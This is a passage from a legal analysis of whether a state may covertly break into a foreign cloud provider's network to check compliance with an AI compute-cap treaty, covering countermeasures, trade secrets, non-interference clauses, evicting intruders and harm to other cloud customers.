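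The words "provided that" can be read in two ways. The Commission notes that a visiting army that fails to pay its agreed rent has broken a promise but has not become an army of occupation. Similarly, if A copies the weights, it might have committed one breach during an otherwise lawful visit. B would argue that the condition limited its consent, so the whole entry was unlawful. The treaty should specify which reading the parties intend, because B's would make A responsible for everything it did in the network.

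### Countermeasures and necessity

One excuse A could give for intruding without consent is that the intrusion was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's breach to make that state comply. Article 49 of the Commission's articles requires an earlier wrongful act by the target. If A enters the network to find out whether B has broken the cap, it does not yet know whether this requirement is met. A state that takes countermeasures is responsible if it is wrong about the breach, so if the job records showed that the laboratory had obeyed the cap, A would be the only state that had acted unlawfully.

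Even a real breach would not justify secret reading. Countermeasures are meant to put pressure on the responsible state, and an intrusion B does not know about puts no pressure on it. A must also first demand that B comply and, except in urgent cases, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. A private laboratory's run would be B's wrongful act only if the treaty obliged B to prevent it, as the institute's draft does by forbidding parties to permit such runs within their jurisdiction.

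A would have a better case if B had openly expelled the treaty's inspectors, because A could prove that breach without an intrusion. A could announce that it would read the cloud company's job records and stop when the inspectors returned. The Commission thinks that a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate when it relates closely to the obligation breached, as this one would. But a countermeasure must also be reversible as far as possible, and A could not make its analysts forget what they had read. The excuse also would not apply to the servers in C, because a state may direct countermeasures only at the state responsible for the breach.

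A state can invoke necessity without an earlier breach. Under Article 25, it may set aside an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and if doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in 1967. After other attempts to stop the oil had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, and no state protested.

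Routine checking fails this test because A cannot point to a particular peril. The case would be harder if a defector from the laboratory told A that a training run starting in two days would produce a model able to design a pandemic virus. That peril would be grave and possibly imminent. The Commission allows some uncertainty about the future, but the evidence reasonably available before A acts must clearly establish the peril, and A would be breaking in partly to learn whether the defector was right.

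The words "only way" are the greater obstacle. A state cannot plead necessity if it has another lawful option, even a slower or more expensive one. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's claim that ecological necessity justified abandoning its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the risks. If the AI treaty gave A a working right to an inspection within 24 hours, A would normally have to ask for one. So the better the agreed checks are, the harder it is to plead necessity. The plea would be most plausible if B had blocked every inspection and A had strong evidence of a specific danger.

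### B's criminal law still applies

Even a well-drafted clause would not by itself change B's criminal law, so B could still try A's officer. In Britain, for example, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The main American computer-crime statute exempts lawfully authorized work by American intelligence agencies but not by foreign ones, so a treaty clause alone might not protect a foreign officer from prosecution in the United States.

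Agreements on foreign troops show how a state can consent to another government's activity and still keep its own criminal law in force. The United States had 103 agreements on the legal status of its forces abroad by the end of 1998, according to Smith and Lederman in *Weapons like to Lightning*, a chapter on American information operations. They warn that such agreements may require the United States to notify the host, or even ask for its consent, before launching a computer operation from a base there. If the operation is a crime under the host's law but not under American law, the host may have the exclusive right to prosecute.

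B could promise in the treaty not to prosecute A's verification staff, but it would need to change its statutes to match. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaching a treaty. If B's prosecutors charged A's officer under an unchanged statute, B would violate the treaty, but its courts might still convict the officer.

The cloud company has not consented either. Article 20 concerns consent between states, so B's permission does not count as the company's. The company therefore keeps whatever claims B's law gives it against intruders. To remove those claims, B would have to pass a law authorizing A's access and probably decide whether to compensate the company. If the law were public, the laboratory would learn which of its records A was allowed to read.

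## Do trade secrets change the answer when the target is a private AI laboratory?

The laboratory in B is a private company, and its competitors in A would pay well for what it knows. The United States has long argued that a state may spy on foreign companies to protect its own security, but may not steal their secrets to help its own companies compete. In January 2014, President Barack Obama issued a directive on intelligence that let American agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, and ruled out collecting them to give American companies a commercial advantage. An agency could copy the design of a foreign jet engine to help the air force defeat the jet, but not to help an American manufacturer build a cheaper engine.

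The distinction suits a country whose companies are ahead, since they have more to lose from theft than to gain from it. It also still allows a lot of spying on companies. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. The US director of national intelligence replied that the United States gathers economic intelligence but does not give trade secrets to American firms. If B caught A reading the laboratory's job records, A would presumably say much the same.

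### The promise of September 2015

Obama and Xi Jinping announced a "common understanding" on commercial hacking at the White House on 25 September 2015. Obama said that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (transcript, USC US-China Institute). Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, expressly including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or ..." (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015).

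This promise is narrower than it sounds. A government that merely tolerates private hackers arguably does not "knowingly support" them. An employee who carries papers out of the building commits no "cyber-enabled" theft. Most importantly, a government may still break into a company and copy its trade secrets for its own army. Under such a promise, A could read the laboratory's job records and even take the model weights for military use.

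The two governments also set up a high-level dialogue, which Rennack and Theohary's note for the US Congress, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, lists among the agreement's main parts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dialogue would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious activity. These reviews gave neither side a way to check whether the other had stopped stealing. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that Obama asked whether the words would be "followed by action". China denied that it had been behind such thefts.

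That November, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of large economies, affirmed in Antalya, Turkey, that no country should conduct or support such theft. Paragraph 26 of their communiqué repeats the words about intent but drops "knowingly", so it covers slightly more conduct. It uses "should", the usual wording of a political commitment.

Early evidence on whether China kept its 2015 promise is mixed, and later evidence mostly suggests that it did not. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen steeply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and China was reorganizing its military hackers at the time. FireEye may also have detected fewer intrusions because the hackers hid them better. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign,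 allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and said that the campaign broke the promise. China denied the accusation.

The 2018 charges also show how hard the intent clause is to apply. The alleged victims included companies in aviation, satellites and pharmaceuticals, but the same group also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. Naval personnel records are an ordinary target for a security service, and a satellite design could serve an army or a manufacturer.

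### What general law and trade-secret treaties cover

Most lawyers who have studied the question think general international law does not distinguish economic cyber espionage from other kinds. According to the CCDCOE, several authors and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* take this view. The reason is that the rules on sovereignty depend on where an intrusion happens and what effects it has, not on who profits. The legal scholar Russell Buchan disagrees.

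The promises of 2015 could have started a customary rule, since the G20 includes most of the states with large intelligence services. But the governments chose political statements over a treaty, and a UN expert group's July 2015 report on state behavior in cyberspace did not mention economic espionage. The American charges of 2018 also weaken the case for a custom, because they allege that one of the two original parties kept stealing.

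A commercial motive would therefore not make a lawful intrusion unlawful, and A's motive of verifying a treaty does not excuse an unlawful one. If the entry view of sovereignty is correct, A violates B's sovereignty by reading the job records, even if no company in A learns anything from them.

The main treaty on trade secrets is the World Trade Organization's 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). Article 39 protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A laboratory's unpublished training method easily fits this definition. Each WTO member must let owners stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using such information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".

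That is a duty to provide legal protection. B must give the laboratory a remedy against a thief under B's law, and A must do the same for foreign owners under its own. Suppose A's intelligence service passed the training method to a company in A that knew where it came from. A would be breaching TRIPS if its courts gave the laboratory no remedy against that company. But if A's officers read a server in B and tell no company, it is hard to identify a protection that A has failed to provide. The CCDCOE notes that there is no consensus among lawyers that agreements like TRIPS protect trade secrets from a foreign state's spying. TRIPS also has a security exception, which A would probably invoke.

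Suing A itself would be even harder. Courts generally give foreign states immunity for governmental acts but not for commercial ones. The CCDCOE cites Erica Häger and Carolina Dackö, who argue that economic espionage may count as commercial when it violates intellectual property rights. Checking a treaty is plainly governmental, so this argument would help the laboratory mainly if A went on to exploit what it took. An investment treaty also fits the case poorly, because such treaties normally protect a foreign investor's property inside the state being sued, and the laboratory's servers are in B.

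### One file with three kinds of value

In the jet engine example, the air force and the manufacturer want the design for different reasons, so an agency can serve one without the other. The two uses are harder to separate for an AI laboratory's training configuration. A needs the configuration to calculate the size of a run from the number of weights and tokens. The same file may also show which data the laboratory used, in what proportions, and with what settings, which a competitor would want. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $2 billion a year by using a method that gets the same results with a fifth less computing.

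The treaty would make secret training methods more valuable. A laboratory with a mediocre method can now compensate by buying more chips, but a cap of 10^25 operations would prevent this, so the best method would produce the best permitted model. A's companies would therefore have more reason to want B's training secrets than before the treaty, and A's intelligence service would have more opportunities to obtain them.

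Even the job records, the least sensitive evidence, have some commercial value. If they show that the laboratory trained a leading model with a tenth of the computing everyone had assumed, a rival in A learns that this is possible. The records don't reveal the method, but the rival now knows that it is worth paying for research to find it.

The military interest is hard to separate from the other two because armies can use the same general-purpose models as businesses. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that Chinese institutions already use, or propose to use, models copied from stronger ones for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. A government that took a rival's weights could honestly describe the theft as a matter of national security, even if its companies later benefited.

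### The American warnings of 2026

American officials already expect foreign services to target AI laboratories. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". He and other former officials argued that China would use stolen AI technology for military and economic ends, and they wanted US agencies to do more to protect those companies (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). The article describes no particular break-in at an AI laboratory, so it is better evidence of what American officials expect than of what China has done. A House hearing on Chinese economic espionage had also turned to AI the month before, though some participants cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier,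 *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026).

The most detailed official accusation concerns a different method, distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in April. Just Security's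 *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that a House committee had already advanced a bill to authorize sanctions.

If these campaigns happened as the agencies describe, it is unclear whether they would break the 2015 promise. The commercial intent is plain. It is less clear that the companies stole a secret, because they collected answers that American firms sell to the public, though in breach of those firms' terms of use. The case for a breach of the promise is weakest on the Chinese government's role. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the advisory as saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop adds that the agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. Awareness falls short of knowing support, and it is debatable whether tacit encouragement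 qualifies.

China rejected the accusation the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral and common practice, says that American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and accuses Washington of double standards. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks.

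The agencies concede that developers commonly distill models for legitimate reasons, so the two governments disagree mainly about which distillation goes beyond ordinary practice. For A and B, the tone of the dispute matters more than its outcome. The advisory describes this copying, done through the models' public services, as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". A government that sees customers who break the terms of use as such a threat is unlikely to regard a foreign intelligence officer inside a laboratory's network as a treaty inspector.

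### Four ways to draw the line

If A and B wanted their treaty to allow verification but forbid commercial theft, they could choose among four tests:

1. A target test forbids intrusion into private companies but allows it against government bodies.
2. A purpose test, like the promise of 2015, forbids intrusion meant to give companies a competitive advantage.
3. A data test allows A to take job records but not code or weights.
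4. A use test allows A to collect what it likes but not to pass it to companies.

The table applies each test to four things that A might do. "Forbidden" and "allowed" refer only to that test.

| What A does | Target | Purpose | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the laboratory's job records and uses them only to judge compliance | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copies the laboratory's training code to check the size of a run, then locks it away | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
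| Reads the job records to judge compliance, and a year later tells a company in A how little computing the laboratory needed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Copies model weights from B's defense ministry for A's own armed forces | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The target test is the easiest to apply and the least useful. It rules out what A wants to do, and B could cheat by placing its forbidden run with a private company. Private companies also work for armies. A report by the chairmen of two House committees, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, has an annex on the Chinese military's cyber force and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai.

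The purpose test allows everything in the table, including the third case, because A had an innocent purpose when it collected the records. The test also requires proof of intent. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Under the American statute, economic espionage requires that the person intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would.

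The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions that August but let the theft convictions stand. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Ding's lawyer argues that prosecutors never clearly said he meant to benefit China at the time he downloaded the files. The Justice Department is appealing.

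American prosecutors had a defendant, his employer's records and an 11-day trial, and still could not satisfy the judge about intent. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove such intent with evidence such as communications and payments. B would have to prove the intent of a foreign intelligence service whose orders are secret and whose offices it cannot search. To show a breach of the 2015 promise, B would also have to prove the opposite intent, to benefit companies rather than the state, which a service that ultimately wants both a stronger economy and a stronger army could sincerely deny.

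The data test avoids questions about motive, and B can at least state it precisely. But a laboratory that plans to cheat can learn from it which file to falsify. If A may read only the job records, it cannot compare them with the training configuration. The test also does not cover the third case, where A misuses a record it was allowed to read.

The use test catches that case and addresses the harm the laboratory cares about most. Washington applied a similar test after Ding's trial. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The department accused his startup of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, and it did not have to show that the startup intended to benefit a state. China's commerce ministry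 objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures". In a treaty, though, the use test would let A keep the laboratory's code and weights indefinitely, and B would have to rely on A not to use them for as long as they remained valuable.

A and B would do best to combine the data test with the use test. Only the first case in the table passes both.

### Could B confirm that A kept to the limits?

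Conditions on what A may take raise the same drafting problems as any conditional consent, but suppose A and B solve them. A promises to read only job records, copy no code or weights, and tell no company what it finds.

A promise to "read but never copy" means little when the reader is in another country. To display a record on a screen in A, the server in B must send it to A, which then has a copy whether or not it saves the file. The promise could instead limit how long A keeps the data, but B cannot observe whether A deletes it.

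The ban on taking code is even harder to police than the ban on taking weights. Weights are so large that B has some chance of noticing the transfer, but the code that trains the model may fill only a few megabytes, less than a busy cloud company's job records for a month. An officer may also need only to read about a new training method, because the valuable idea can fit in a paragraph.

A could keep the analysts who see the records away from anyone who deals with industry, make it a crime to pass anything on, and let the analysts report only whether the laboratory exceeded the cap and by how much. These safeguards are worthwhile against a careless or corrupt official, but they do little against a government that decides to break its promise, and B would have to take A's word that they exist.

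The International Court of Justice considered a promise of this kind in the dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia. Australia's attorney general had promised in writing that no part of the government would use the seized documents in connection with the Timor Sea negotiations or the legal proceedings, though it could still use them for national security. The court had no reason to doubt Australia's good faith and said the promise reduced the risk to Timor-Leste. But it thought some risk remained once officials could read the material, and it ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed. B would be in a worse position, because Timor-Leste at least knew what Australia had taken.

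B could watch for signs of misuse, such as a company in A suddenly adopting an unpublished method. But researchers often reach the same idea independently, and the company might have hired one of the laboratory's former staff or distilled its model. The laboratory could also plant a distinctive false result in its files and wait to see whether a competitor acted on it. That might expose a theft, but if nothing happened, B would not know whether A had kept its promise or had recognized the result as false. False files would also make the laboratory's genuine records less credible as evidence of compliance, and if A relied on the false files to judge the size of a run, it might falsely accuse B of a breach.

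## Would evicting an intruder count as interference with verification?

If engineers at the cloud company in B notice an unknown user copying job records, they will normally try to shut that user out. Security teams call this eviction: finding an intruder in a network and removing its access. Suppose that the intruder works for A, and that the AI treaty contains a non-interference clause. A could then argue as follows:

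1. B has promised not to interfere with A's national technical means.
2. A's access to the company's network is one of those means.
3. Eviction ends that access, so it interferes with it.
4. B therefore breaches the treaty when the company evicts A.

If this argument is right, a treaty about training runs would also oblige B to let foreign intelligence officers keep their access to its companies' computers. Few governments would knowingly sign such a treaty. But A would have the same complaint if B disabled one of A's satellites, so the argument deserves an answer.

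### What counts as interfering

The 1972 agreements do not define "interfere", and later negotiators reused the word with little change. US government commentaries on the CTBT and New START both say that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" the other side's means of verification. Jamming usually leaves the equipment intact, so interference need not involve damage. But "otherwise interfere" is circular, so it is unclear what else counts as interference.

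Radio law uses a similarly broad definition. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Jamming the lines*, the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union defines interference as harmful if it "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service. The constitution protects only services that follow the union's regulations. The 2010 American space policy required the Pentagon to counter efforts to "interfere with or attack" space systems. Arms Control Wonk (2010) inferred from this wording that "attack" is narrower than "interference".

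Interference can also be accidental. SALT II instructed the commission that handled compliance questions to consider "unintended interference" with national technical means, which suggests that the word covers more than deliberate acts. Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, goes further and argues that the non-interference clauses already outlaw any further anti-satellite test that creates debris, because orbits are now so crowded that the debris would "sooner or later" interfere with a verification satellite. On this reading, a state can breach the clause by an act aimed at something else, even if the harm comes years later.

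Koplow expects the thesis to surprise most readers. It would help A, because almost any improvement to B's computer security will sooner or later lock A out of something. Read that broadly, the clause would forbid B to maintain its own computers. Koplow's reasoning need not extend that far, since a debris test endangers everyone's satellites, and those satellites are clearly lawful, while A's intrusion may not be. But even under a narrow definition of interference, eviction stops A from collecting evidence as surely as jamming does. A is therefore probably right that eviction is interference, and its argument depends on whether the treaty protected its access at all.

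### Which means the clause protects

The 1972 clause protects only lawful means of verification, so A can complain of eviction only if it entered the network lawfully. Governments disagree about whether such intrusion is lawful. A would also have to show that "national technical means" includes intrusion.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) gives a state in B's position two further answers. Paragraph 6 of Article IV makes the promise not to interfere "without prejudice" to each state's right to protect sensitive sites and activities unrelated to the treaty. Paragraph 7 states that right directly and extends it to preventing the disclosure of unrelated confidential information. The American commentary describes the permitted measures as those a state "deems necessary", which would let B judge for itself. Those words are not in the treaty, so a court might still ask whether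 B had acted reasonably.

Suppose A and B copied both paragraphs into their AI treaty. The job records of a large training run relate to the treaty, so B could not use paragraph 7 to withhold them. But A's access may also reach unrelated material, such as the patient files of a hospital that rents servers from the cloud company. If so, the company cannot protect the hospital without also cutting A off from the job records. A could reply that B should have chosen a narrower measure, such as moving the hospital's files. But an engineer who has just found an intruder rarely knows how far the intruder's access extends, and "without prejudice" suggests that B's right to protect unrelated material comes first.

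Paragraph 2 also requires verification to be limited to the treaty's subject and carried out "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still achieves its aims. These limits may apply only to the treaty's international system, not to what states do on their own. If the AI treaty also applied them to national technical means, A could hardly justify having access to a whole network to read one customer's bills.

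B would have these protections only if the negotiators wrote them into the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the parties no similar right in its article on national technical means. The draft requires inspectors and the body that gathers the coalition's information to protect any secrets they receive, but it has no rule on what a state may do to keep an intelligence service out.

### Why a satellite is easier to leave alone

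A state that leaves a satellite alone gives up little beyond what the satellite can see. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* argues that a promise of non-interference would let each power keep a basic awareness of the other's forces, which would ease fears of an arms race. Satellite owners also need the promise because satellites are hard to defend. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that a jammer costing $170,000 can threaten a network worth billions.

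The access to the cloud company's network that shows A the job records might also let it copy the weights or halt a run, and B cannot tell which of these A intends. This could become awkward under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which also permits sabotage by cyber operations as a last resort. If the draft's "cyber" means of verification included intrusion, and evicting an intruder counted as interference, B would have promised to leave in place access that A might later use for sabotage.

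The weakness that let A into the network may also let in criminals or another intelligence service, and the company cannot leave it open for A alone. A's satellite, by contrast, does not help a third country to photograph B.

Eviction also differs from blinding a satellite in whose property is affected. B would blind a satellite by acting on A's equipment outside B's territory, whereas the cloud company evicts A by changing passwords and repairing its own machines. If A has left its own software on a server, deleting that software is closer to destroying a sensor planted in a test center, which the 1972 clause was hardly meant to protect. Eviction is therefore more like putting a roof over a shipyard than blinding a satellite, and A might do better to complain of concealment.

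### Interference and concealment

A state interferes when it stops the other side's instrument from working, for example by jamming a satellite's radio link. It conceals when it hides what the instrument would have found, for example by stretching a net over a missile silo. A treaty can ban one without the other. The CTBT's general provisions on verification forbid interference but not concealment.

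The 1972 agreements and SALT II banned only deliberate concealment, which SALT II defined as measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". SALT II let each side encrypt the data that missiles transmit during test flights except where this impeded verification, and this compromise led to years of American complaints about Soviet encryption. New START left out the word "deliberate" and banned concealment measures that impede verification. The difference could matter if a cloud company encrypts every customer's job records. The encryption makes verification harder for A, but its purpose is to protect customers, so A could object only under New START's wording. Under either wording, A would have a good case if B's government ordered special protection for the records of a single laboratory that was exceeding the cap.

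Negotiators also took care not to ban ordinary practices. In 1972 they exempted building and repairing weapons, and New START's ban did not apply to covers used at missile bases or to shelters that protected weapons from the environment. According to the United States, banning these would have disrupted normal operations. Scher and colleagues include no such exemption, although software needs repair far more often than submarines do.

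### Five ways to lose an intruder

Suppose that the AI treaty contains both clauses in their 1972 form, and make the assumption most favorable to A, that its entry was lawful and counts as national technical means. (Without that assumption, none of the removals below breaches the non-interference clause.)

In the simplest case, the company installs a software update on all its servers that happens to close the gap A was using. On a reading as broad as Koplow's, this might be interference. The SALT II approach would treat it as unintended and give the two governments a place to discuss it, which seems more sensible. B never promised to preserve the flaws in its companies' software. The update also isn't concealment, since the company installed it for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

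The company might instead notice an intruder, fail to identify it and remove it anyway. It knows that it is shutting somebody out, but it cannot be deliberately hiding from A if it doesn't know that A is there. To complain about the removal, A would also have to admit that the intruder was its own, which would show B how A got in and might expose A's officers to prosecution. A would give away much less by complaining about a jammed satellite, because B already knows the satellite exists.

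A's case is strongest when B's intelligence service has traced the intrusion to A and tells the company to remove it. B cannot then claim that the interference was accidental. Under the assumptions made here, B has breached the treaty, unless the treaty includes a right like the one in paragraph 7 and B was protecting unrelated material. B therefore has a strong reason to insist on such a right, or to exclude intrusion from national technical means. Even if the treaty expressly allowed A to read job records, B would not have to tolerate anything more, so the company could still evict A for copying weights.

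An eviction can amount to concealment if it is timed to hide something. Suppose B has watched A in the network for three months and has the company remove A on a Monday, and on Tuesday the laboratory starts an enormous training run. B may well have acted to hide the run, but the coincidence proves little by itself. If the company updates its servers every two weeks, half of all training runs will start within a week after an update by chance. Testimony would be better evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects employees who report "evasion of verification", which could include an engineer who was told why the eviction had to happen that Monday. Even without proof of a breach, A would have a good reason to ask for an inspection.

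Finally, B might leave A in the network and show it false job records. This resembles jamming, which counts as interference even though the receiver still works, so B would have a weak defense if it said that A's access still works. It is also worse for A than eviction, because A would mistake the records for evidence, whereas after eviction it would know that it lacked evidence. If the false records hide a forbidden run, showing them to A is deliberate concealment on any sensible reading. Security teams also plant decoy files for innocent reasons, such as learning what an intruder is looking for. A fake customer list does no harm to verification, but a fake record of a training run might, even if the company planted it to catch criminals. The treaty could forbid false records of training runs and allow other decoys.

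### What the cloud company must do

The non-interference clause binds B, but the engineers who evict A work for a private company. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's acts do not normally count as the state's unless the state directs or controls them. B has therefore probably not interfered if the company acts on its own initiative, but it has if its intelligence service ordered the eviction. The case is harder if the company evicts A because B's law requires it to keep its systems secure. B made that law, but probably before A's intrusion and with criminals in mind.

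Such laws are already common. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Under the detailed rules for cloud providers, an incident counts as significant if it could expose the provider's own trade secrets. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect them and the infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is also the cap in A and B's treaty, so a laboratory might owe this duty for its older models but not for new ones that obey the cap.

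California requires businesses to protect residents' personal information with reasonable security and generally to tell those affected by a breach within 30 days. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, and the state can fine them for not following their own plan. They must report unauthorized access to the weights only if it results in death or injury, so a spy who reads the job records would not trigger that duty.

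None of these laws makes an exception for an intruder who is checking compliance with a treaty. California lets companies delay telling residents about a breach if the police say the notice would impede a criminal investigation, but the delay applies only to the notice. If B had similar laws and wanted A to stay in the network, B would have to change them, or the company could be punished for cooperating.

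The company would also need a way to recognize A. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes how hard it is for the owner of a jammed satellite to tell whether the jamming was intentional, or whether a state or a business did it. A network defender has much the same trouble with an unfamiliar account. A could give the company a secret sign to identify A's officers, but anyone who stole the sign could pose as A.

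### Rules that A and B could adopt

Most of the old bans on interference have lapsed, as Gleason and Riesbeck warned in *Noninterference with National Technical Means* before New START ended, so A and B would be fairly free to write their own clause. The simplest improvement would be to exempt ordinary security work, for instance by agreeing that "a measure to secure a computer system is neither interference nor concealment unless its purpose is to hide conduct that this Treaty forbids." This would cover updating software and evicting any intruder, including A. It would be better than copying the 1972 exemption for "current" practices, because defenders must change their practices whenever someone finds a new way in.

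B could abuse this rule by presenting concealment as security, and A would have to prove B's purpose. Records made at the time would help show that purpose. A change that the company approved months earlier and applied to every customer is more convincing as a security measure than one it made overnight for a single laboratory.

A and B could also require notice and consultation. Under New START, a party that thought its own actions might look ambiguous had to reassure the other, for example by giving information in advance. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. These periods are reasonable after an eviction but far too long before one, because B cannot leave an unknown intruder in place for 36 hours while diplomats ask whose it is.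 A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 200 gigabytes of model weights in under half an hour.

Reporting an eviction afterward also has a drawback, because B would be telling a rival about a break-in that someone else may have carried out. A would then have to admit the intrusion, deny it or refuse to answer. For these reasons, a general duty to report evictions is probably a bad idea, though B could reasonably agree to answer questions about a particular one.

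Under a better rule, it would matter less why A lost its access. The treaty could give each side a few inspections a year that require no stated reason and no one's approval. After a suspicious eviction, A could use one to see the job records without admitting that it had ever been in the network. The company could still remove every intruder it found, including A.

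## Who else is harmed when a state breaks into shared cloud systems?

The cloud company that hosts the laboratory may also serve hospitals, banks and ministries in B and other countries. These customers have no part in the laboratory's training runs, but they share equipment and software with it, so A's intrusion could expose their data or leave them with large bills.

### What cloud customers share

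A cloud company splits many of its physical servers among several customers and relies on software to keep those customers apart. It runs an identity system that checks who each user is and controls what they can open. It also updates the software on thousands of machines at once. Sharing makes the service cheap, but a weakness in any shared part can affect everyone who depends on it.

How many bystanders A puts at risk depends on where it enters. If it enters only the machines the laboratory rents, the barriers between customers should still protect everyone else. But the company creates the job records itself, for operations and billing, so it probably keeps them in management systems that cover every customer. Collecting these records, the least sensitive evidence about the laboratory, may therefore pose the greatest risk to other customers. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's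 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of American officials and private experts, an intruder inside a cloud provider can quickly get into position to compromise its customers' data and networks.

### Three spying campaigns and an attack

The board was investigating a case of this kind. In May 2023 a hacking group that it describes as affiliated with China began reading email that Microsoft hosts for its customers. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's system uses to certify users' identities. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work on organizations' accounts too. The group could therefore read essentially any mailbox on the service. It chose 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It had access to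 some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Other users of the service were spared only because the group did not target them. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, using a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive license, and Microsoft canceled the key on 24 June. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key, and the Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that the group had taken others.

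The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 reached its targets through SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network management software. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's network as early as January 2019. It then hid a backdoor in updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received a compromised update, but the service went on to spy on fewer than 100 of them, including nine US federal agencies. EuRepoC (2024), a European database of cyber incidents, also lists six EU institutions among the targets. A security company found the first evidence in November 2020.

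In early 2021 hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server. Organizations run this email software on their own premises rather than in the cloud, but every copy contained the same flaws. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) blames hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. CCDCOE's *Microsoft Exchange Server data breach (2021)* lists the Norwegian parliament, Chile's financial regulator and the European Banking Authority among the victims, and reports that China denied involvement.

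Estimates of the damage vary. The UK Government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible* counts over a quarter of a million affected servers, while the Government of Canada's *Statement on China's cyber campaigns* (2021) estimates 400,000. GAO also gives 400,000, but as the number of customers at risk, which may explain why Canada's figure is higher than Britain's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cites reports of at least 30,000 compromised organizations in the United States alone.

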